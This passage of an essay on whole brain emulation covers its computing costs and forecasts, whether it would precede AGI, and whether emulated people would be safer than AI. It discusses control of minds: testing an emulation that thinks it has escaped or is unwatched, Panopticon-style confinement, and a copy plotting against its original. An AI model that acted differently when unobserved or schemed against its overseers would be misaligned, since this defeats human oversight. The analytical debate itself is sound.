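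Even 200,000 chips would be too few for this method, because the chips also have to fetch data from memory. Each synapse needs about 16 bytes, and reading the data for every synapse 10,000 times a second would take roughly nine million H100s.

A better method updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Most neurons fire only a few times a second or less, so almost all the updates in the first method change nothing important. At one spike a second and about 100 operations per spike, the synapses need only 1.7×10¹⁶ operations a second. The neurons still need 3×10¹⁷, so the total falls about 44-fold, to a level 5,000 chips could handle. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a saving of several orders of magnitude, which seems too high if the neurons still update at every step. Schons gives 1 million to 10 million operations a second for a neuron and its synapses, or about 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ for a whole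 human brain, which agrees with the lower total.

Memory then sets the number of chips:

1.7×10¹⁴ synapses × 16 bytes = 2.7 petabytes
2.7 petabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes per chip ≈ 34,000 chips

Including long-term learning would roughly double the memory needed for each synapse, and storing some numbers less precisely would save about a third. Together these changes bring the total to around 40,000 chips. If the emulation could work without its weakest synapses, 10,000 to 20,000 chips might be enough, but nobody has tested this on a realistic brain model. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, an emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. With 20,000 chips, it would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year.

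More chips wouldn't make the emulation much faster, because every chip has to finish one step before any can start the next. With 20,000 chips, the neuron calculations take about a tenth of the time available in each real-time step. Communication takes up some of the rest, so the emulation could plausibly run at perhaps five times real time, but not a hundred.

The nearest thing to a test is a 2024 model by Jianfeng Feng's team at Fudan University in Shanghai. It has 86 billion simple neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. On 14,012 graphics chips, it ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. At the slowest speed, one simulated day would take about four months. The main delay was moving data between chips. The team estimated the model's connections from MRI scans of Feng's brain, which can't show individual neurons, so the model is not an emulation.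 But it shows that a computer can run a network with as many neurons as a human brain.

### Forecasts

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 when a $1 million computer could emulate a human brain at each level of detail. They extrapolated from past trends in the price of computing.

| Level of detail | Operations per second | Projected year |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
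| Electrophysiology | 10²² | 2033 |
| Metabolome | 10²⁵ | 2044 |
| Proteome | 10²⁶ | 2048 |
| Distribution of complexes | 10³⁰ | 2063 |

The first date was much too early. El Capitan, a supercomputer completed in 2024, performs about 1.7×10¹⁸ operations a second, and machines of its class cost around $600 million, so hardware for this level of detail still cost hundreds of times more than the roadmap projected for 2019. The table also covers only the computer, and even a powerful enough one would be of little use without a scan or update rules.

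Sandberg tried to include the other requirements in a 2014 paper, *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. The model picks random values for the unknowns, such as the level of detail required and the pace of progress in computing and scanning, and calculates when emulation would arrive. Over many runs, the median date was around 2060, counting only the runs in which emulation arrives at all. The result depends on Sandberg's own guesses about the range of each unknown.

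Neuroscientists expect a longer wait. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston et al., 2025) surveyed 312 of them. The median respondent expected a successful emulation of the worm *C. elegans* around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125, and gave only about a 40% chance that the structure of a preserved brain contains enough information to create an emulation. The dates are weak evidence, since expertise in memory doesn't make someone good at predicting technology a century ahead. But the 40% estimate concerns the respondents' own field, so it is a reason to take the problem of update rules seriously.

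Funding could change all these dates. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

### Which comes first

AGI will very probably arrive before human emulation. On 20 November 2026, the evaluation group METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the best public AI models succeed about half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. The limit was about one hour in March 2025, and METR estimates that it now doubles about every 3.6 months. The tasks mostly involve software, so the trend doesn't give a date for AGI. But emulation is much further behind. Nobody has faithfully emulated a worm, mapped a whole mouse brain or found reliable rules for long-term learning. Emulation would probably come first only if AI progress stopped for decades while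 neuroscience continued.

If AGI comes first, it may build the first human emulation. Forecasts that assume human researchers do the work could then be decades too late. AI could take over the tracing, design better experiments and write faster simulation software. It might even work out some of the update rules by simulating the molecules in a synapse, though today that costs far more than doing the experiment.

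Some steps would still take time, however intelligent the AI was:

1. Human neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before experiments on learning can begin.
2. The researchers would have to test the whole process on mice. Scanning destroys the brain, so if they forgot to label an important protein, they couldn't go back for it. Even a fast cycle of scanning, running and correcting might take two months.
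3. A human brain needs several weeks of chemical preparation. The imaging would take a year with 16,000 of the fast microscopes that nobody has yet built, or three months with 64,000.

If everything worked the first time, these steps might take about six months and cost around $10 billion. They would more likely take a year or more, because some experiments would fail and a careful team would probably also test the process on monkeys. Memory tests would add further delay. To compare how well an emulated mouse and a real mouse remember something after six months, researchers have to wait six months for the real mouse.

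A very advanced AI might find a faster method, such as scanning a living brain without damaging it. That looks difficult because light scatters after a millimetre or so of brain tissue, and MRI signals become too weak at the scale of a synapse. The delay could also be much longer than a year if people with access to AGI had little reason to spend billions of dollars on copying a brain.

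## Would emulated people be safer than AI built from scratch?

A powerful AI with the wrong goals could do enormous harm, and nobody knows how to define fairness or happiness precisely enough for a machine to follow. AI researchers call the task of giving AI the right goals alignment. Emulation seems to avoid part of this problem. An emulation of a decent person would care about fairness because the person did, so its makers could copy those values without defining them.

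*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, an online essay, treats emulation as proof that alignment is possible in principle, because a person's emulation could think faster than the person and still wish them well. The essay claims that a typical emulation would care at least a little about the person it was copied from and wouldn't want that person killed. It also claims that, for some people, an emulation could act almost entirely on the original person's wishes.

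Salamon made a more practical case in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman. Emulation is "not a stable state", because if human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster. Salamon thought emulations would probably improve the odds of a good outcome when that AI arrives. Suppose one country is four years ahead of its rivals, as the United States was with the atomic bomb. If its emulated researchers think 1,000 times faster than people, they have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety. Society could also prepare for emulations, because they would behave more or less like people.

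Emulated people might also help by checking an AI's decisions at closer to its own speed and by narrowing the gap in power between people and AI. If they did useful work, companies would have less reason to build riskier systems.

All this depends on four premises:

1. A faithful copy of a person keeps that person's values, and those values are good enough.
2. The values survive copying, speeding up and self-modification.
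3. The research doesn't produce unsafe brain-inspired AI first.
4. Emulations arrive in time and can do something that other AI and living people can't.

### Would a copy keep the person's values?

An emulation inherits a person's values only if it accurately reproduces whatever parts of the brain produce them. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical memo from 2026, points out how easily chemistry changes people. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotions, and a difference of one amino acid in an enzyme called COMT measurably affects how they think. Small errors in the emulation's update rules could have similar effects and might leave it "effectively drunk or insane".

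Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, is more optimistic because brains tolerate small disturbances, and psychologists and psychiatrists already know something about detecting antisocial tendencies. People can lose a surprising amount of brain tissue and still think and speak, because an injury affects one place and the rest of the brain can partly compensate. But a wrong update rule would act more like a drug, affecting every synapse that follows it, all over the brain. Screening would catch gross errors but could miss the gradual change that slightly wrong learning rules might cause.

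Researchers who can't find a learning rule may also be tempted to train a substitute until the model performs well. Training can make up for bad wiring, as the virtual flies showed, and it might make up for bad learning rules too. The resulting model could be competent without being kind, because testing whether it solves problems is much easier than testing whether it would treat people well in an untested situation. Each trained substitute therefore weakens the argument that the emulation has human values because it is a copy of a human.

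Even a perfect emulation would have the moral flaws of the person it copied. In the comments on *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, one reader describes a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on anyone else, and argues that a superintelligence with such values would be as dangerous as a rogue machine. The author replies that the plan is to emulate more than ten people at first, and perhaps everyone eventually, so that the others could unite against a bad one, as people do now. That would work only if no emulation gained a decisive lead before the others could react.

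Choosing carefully whom to emulate would help make emulations safer. Eth expects the public debate over the first emulations to favour people who are more ethical than average. But scanning destroys the brain, so living volunteers might be unusually willing to take risks, which is a bad trait in someone about to handle dangerous technology. Using the preserved brains of people who had died would reduce this problem. Another commenter on the essay notes that a group chosen for skill in philosophy would have a far higher share of atheists than the population, and many people would object to giving such a group so much power. The essay doesn't claim to solve this problem. It rejects the idea of shared "human values" and claims only that an emulation could be aligned with one person.

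The memo questions whether a human copy would be more trustworthy than other AI. Developers can see much of what happens inside a language model, and by the time emulations exist they will have put far more work into designing and testing AI. This comparison is a little unfair to emulations, because they are software too, and researchers could record every simulated neuron and repeat a test from exactly the same starting state. Researchers could also draw on thousands of years of experience with people. But power has corrupted many people, and we have no experience of how a person behaves as one of a thousand copies.

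### Would the values last?

People's values change over an ordinary life, and an emulation's would too. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* accepts that, without countermeasures, a copy would drift from its original until perhaps only the weak claim held. When a commenter raised the same worry, the author replied that people usually endorse how their values have changed. The commenter was unconvinced, since people naturally approve of whatever values they hold now. A better test is whether the earlier self would have approved, and it might be horrified by several centuries of drift.

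Salamon mentions that one could counter the drift by saving a copy at a good moment and restarting from it later. This would stop the drift but also erase whatever the emulation had learned since the copy was saved, so an emulated researcher who was restarted every week couldn't spend 4,000 years on a hard problem. Written notes would preserve some results, but not the skill and judgement that come from doing the work.

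The 4,000 years are doubtful anyway, because an emulation on the chips considered in the previous section might run about five times faster than a person. At that speed, a four-year lead would give it 20 years of thinking time. More copies could do more work in those 20 years, but they would help less with problems that have to be solved one step after another.

Emulations might also try to make themselves more intelligent. Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", a program so tangled that its owner can't safely change one part. Experimenters could still try to improve it without understanding it, by making random changes to many copies and keeping the ones that scored best on tests. This wouldn't protect compassion unless the tests measured it. Most changes would do damage, so the experimenters would create many broken minds. The emulations most willing to do this to their own copies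 might be the least compassionate to begin with. Eth sees the tangle as an advantage because it would slow self-improvement and give people more time to stop an emulation that went wrong.

Nick Bostrom raised a different objection in *Superintelligence* (2014). AI built from scratch has a higher ceiling than a human brain, so it would probably follow emulation and bring a second dangerous transition. A world that went straight to AI would face only one. To put this in numbers, let e be the chance that the arrival of emulations ends in catastrophe, r the chance that AI does if it comes first, and r′ the chance that AI does if emulations come before it. Emulation first is safer only if

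(1 − e)(1 − r′) > 1 − r

Suppose e is 5% and r is 20%. Emulations would then have to reduce the later risk from 20% to about 16% to break even. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show that Salamon and Eth need to establish both that emulations would be safe and that they would make the later AI safer by enough to outweigh the risk they add.

Eth thinks emulated people would be safer than AI built from scratch. Emulated researchers could be chosen for ability and good character, and they could give an AI far more examples of human judgement than living people could. If such a team couldn't build safe AI, ordinary people would be even less likely to manage it.

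Market forces might lead to a different team. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagined a world in which renting an emulation is cheaper than hiring a person, so companies copy the most profitable workers in huge numbers. Eth draws mixed lessons from this scenario. Hanson expects these workers to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today, and probably more law-abiding and better prepared for disasters. But their economy would be much more competitive, and firms racing to build AI might treat safety as optional.

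Hanson's world requires emulations to become cheap long before other AI can do the same jobs. At the costs given in the previous section, an hour of an emulation's thinking would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with the memo's figure of about $200 for a senior human professional. The first emulations would therefore work for governments or very rich companies, whose values would matter more than selection in a labour market.

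### The danger of partial success

The research might do harm before it produces any emulation. Long before researchers can copy a whole person, they may discover how the cortex learns so much from so little experience. An AI company could use that discovery without copying the circuits that make people care about one another. Researchers would probably work out the learning methods first, because AI developers can easily tell when a learning method works, while nobody has a comparable test for compassion. On this argument, complete success would be very good, but partial success, whether slight or substantial, would make things worse.

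Eth also follows Bostrom in ranking brain-inspired AI as the most dangerous of three routes. It would be messy like a brain, and so hard to align, but it wouldn't inherit a person's values. AI built from scratch wouldn't inherit them either, though Eth expected its design to be tidier. Emulation would be the messiest but still the safest, because the copy would keep the person's values. Safety therefore falls and then rises steeply as systems become more similar to the human brain, a pattern Eth calls a J-curve. The initial fall looks smaller now than in 2017, because the leading AI systems built from scratch are huge trained networks, which are far from tidy.

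Supporters of brain mapping have a good reply to part of this. A connectome can hold traces of what an animal has learned but shows much less about how it learns. Scientists have also studied the mouse cortex for decades, so a map of the whole brain might give AI developers little new to use. It might reveal more about the older regions beneath the cortex, where thousands of small groups of neurons produce drives such as hunger and loneliness. If some of these groups also contribute to compassion, studying them could help with alignment. But this reply doesn't apply to emulation, which also needs the update rules, the part most likely to reveal how brains learn.

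Working in secret is another possible answer, but a project big enough to emulate a person would employ thousands of people over many years, and some would leave for AI companies. A third reply is that AI companies are improving their systems quickly without any help from neuroscience. The 2026 memo tries to measure how much difference the help would make. It estimates that neuroscience contributes about 3% of AI progress, and that $100 million would pay for about 7% of a year's relevant neuroscience:

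0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

The money would bring AGI forward by about a day (range: 0.2 to 4 days). The high end allows for a rare discovery that saves AI developers several years.

The memo's estimate is reasonable for $100 million, but that is far too little to emulate a person. If the effect grows in proportion to spending, a $10 billion programme would speed up AI by about two and a half months, or by a year at the high end. Even that may be too low, because a successful programme would have to find the brain's learning rules, which past neuroscience didn't do. The estimate is a good reason not to worry about a few more laboratories, but not a good reason to dismiss the danger of a programme that nearly succeeds.

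This premise is also in tension with the next one. If an emulation could do something important that no AI can do, then the researchers must have put a new ability into a computer, perhaps years before they finished copying a person. If it couldn't, the research would be less dangerous but the emulation would be less useful. Valuing emulations for their trustworthiness rather than their abilities resolves the tension, but the argument then depends more on the doubtful premise that their values are good and will last.

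Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg argued in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013) that the risk depends on which technology matures last. If computing matures last, the first emulations will be slow and expensive, and society will have time to adapt. If understanding matures last, many brains may already have been scanned when researchers learn how to run them, so the first emulations will be copies of many different people. Eckersley and Sandberg thought this might be safer too, though they were less sure. If scanning matures last, copies of one or two people could fill the available computers before anyone else is scanned.

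Computing is now more advanced than brain scanning or neuroscience, so the gradual path that Eckersley and Sandberg preferred has become less likely. High running costs would still limit the number of emulations at first. Eckersley and Sandberg also stressed computer security, because anyone who can steal computing time can use it to run stolen emulations.

Eth advised developing tiny probes that record chemical and electrical signals inside a living brain. He expected the probes to help emulation more than brain-inspired AI, because an emulation needs that detail and brain-inspired AI may need only general principles. But recordings of synapses changing as an animal learns are also the data someone would want for working out how the brain learns, so safety depends on who gets the recordings as well as who needs them most.

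### Would they arrive in time to help?

According to the memo, emulations would have little to do if AGI came first, which seems very likely. All the AI chips in the world at the end of 2025 could have run only about 900 emulations, and the 20,000 chips needed for each one could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. An AI company that waited for emulated safety researchers would lose to one that didn't. The memo therefore concludes that emulations could matter only if governments stopped the development of more powerful AI.

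It puts the chance of this at 1%. That combines a 10% chance that copies of trusted people would be useful at all with a 10% chance that, if so, countries could agree on a halt. It then asks whether spending money now would help emulations arrive before the halt collapsed. Suppose that building one takes T = 12 months after AGI, that $100 million spent beforehand saves Δ = 0.3 months, and that the halt has a chance h of collapsing each month. The chance that the saved time makes the difference is about

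h·Δ·e^(−hT)

Here e is the constant 2.718. The result peaks at Δ/(eT), or about 0.9%, when h = 1/T. The memo uses 0.3% as a more typical value, and assumes that emulations arriving in time would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplying 1%, 0.3% and 10% gives a risk reduction of three in a million for $100 million. Every input is a guess, and the 0.3 months is a large part of why the reduction is so small. The result is an argument against spending the money now, but is much weaker evidence about whether emulations would be useful if they existed.

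The best answer to the memo is that a halt would remove most of its objections. Emulations wouldn't have to compete with stronger AI, because nobody would be allowed to build it. Many of the chips intended for training AI would be idle. A million of them could run 50 emulated researchers, who at five times human speed would do about 250 years of thinking each year. At normal rental prices this would cost about $17.5 billion a year, which is small compared with the hundreds of billions now going into AI. There also has to be a safe way to end a halt, and these researchers could work on finding one. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* relies on a pause for the same reason.

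Salamon suggested reaching that position by using a partly controlled AI to help build the emulations, which would then help build a better AI. The first AI would have to be capable enough to solve most of neuroscience but still safe to use, and governments would have to halt further AI development until the emulations were ready, probably for a year or more. During that time emulation researchers would be learning how brains think, which is the kind of knowledge a halt is meant to restrict. A government could allow only a few closely guarded laboratories to do the work, but then a small group would decide whom to copy.

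### The rights of an emulation

Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if an emulation is as human as its makers hoped, the measures used to make it safe could seriously wrong it. In their view, a system deserves moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests of its own, even without proof that it is conscious. An accurate emulation is a strong candidate for such consideration because it reproduces the causes of a person's behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

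Their example is Emma, an emulation built in 2080 by a fictional company after disasters have led governments to halt other advanced AI. Emma's makers combine brain scans from thousands of volunteers, and her early versions are confused and possibly in distress. Once she can think clearly, the company lets her believe that she has escaped, to see what she will do. If she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tries again. It puts her through betrayal and bereavement to check that her goals remain stable. It also finds that she does office work most productively when she thinks she has just returned from a holiday.

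Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in this treatment: creating Emma for such a purpose, destroying her copies, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, watching her constantly, exploiting her labour, confining her, stunting her abilities and denying her political rights. The company can't easily claim self-defence, because it chose to create the danger. It also can't rely on Emma saying that she is happy to work for nothing, because it shaped her to say so.

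Salamon's platform would use some of the same methods. The talk describes repeatedly testing an emulated person from a saved state and confining the copies to narrow roles. It compares this arrangement to the Panopticon, a prison designed so that inmates never know when a guard is watching. Salamon acknowledged that moral objections might prevent it. These objections are stronger for emulations than for other AI, because the evidence that an emulation has human values is also evidence that it can suffer as a human does.

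Emulating one willing adult would avoid some of Emma's problems. The volunteer could agree before the scan to be watched, work for a fixed time and have no internet access, and nobody would have altered their mind to make them agree. But the copy might later disagree, and it is doubtful that a person can sign away the freedom of someone who will wake up later with the same memories. The developers could promise the copy pay, company, a pleasant place to live and the right to stop.

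Good treatment would also make the emulation safer. The essay on uploading concedes that a copy forced to work constantly for no reward might plot against its original, as many people would. But the developers would want to know how the emulation behaves when it thinks nobody is watching, which is hard to find out without deceiving it.
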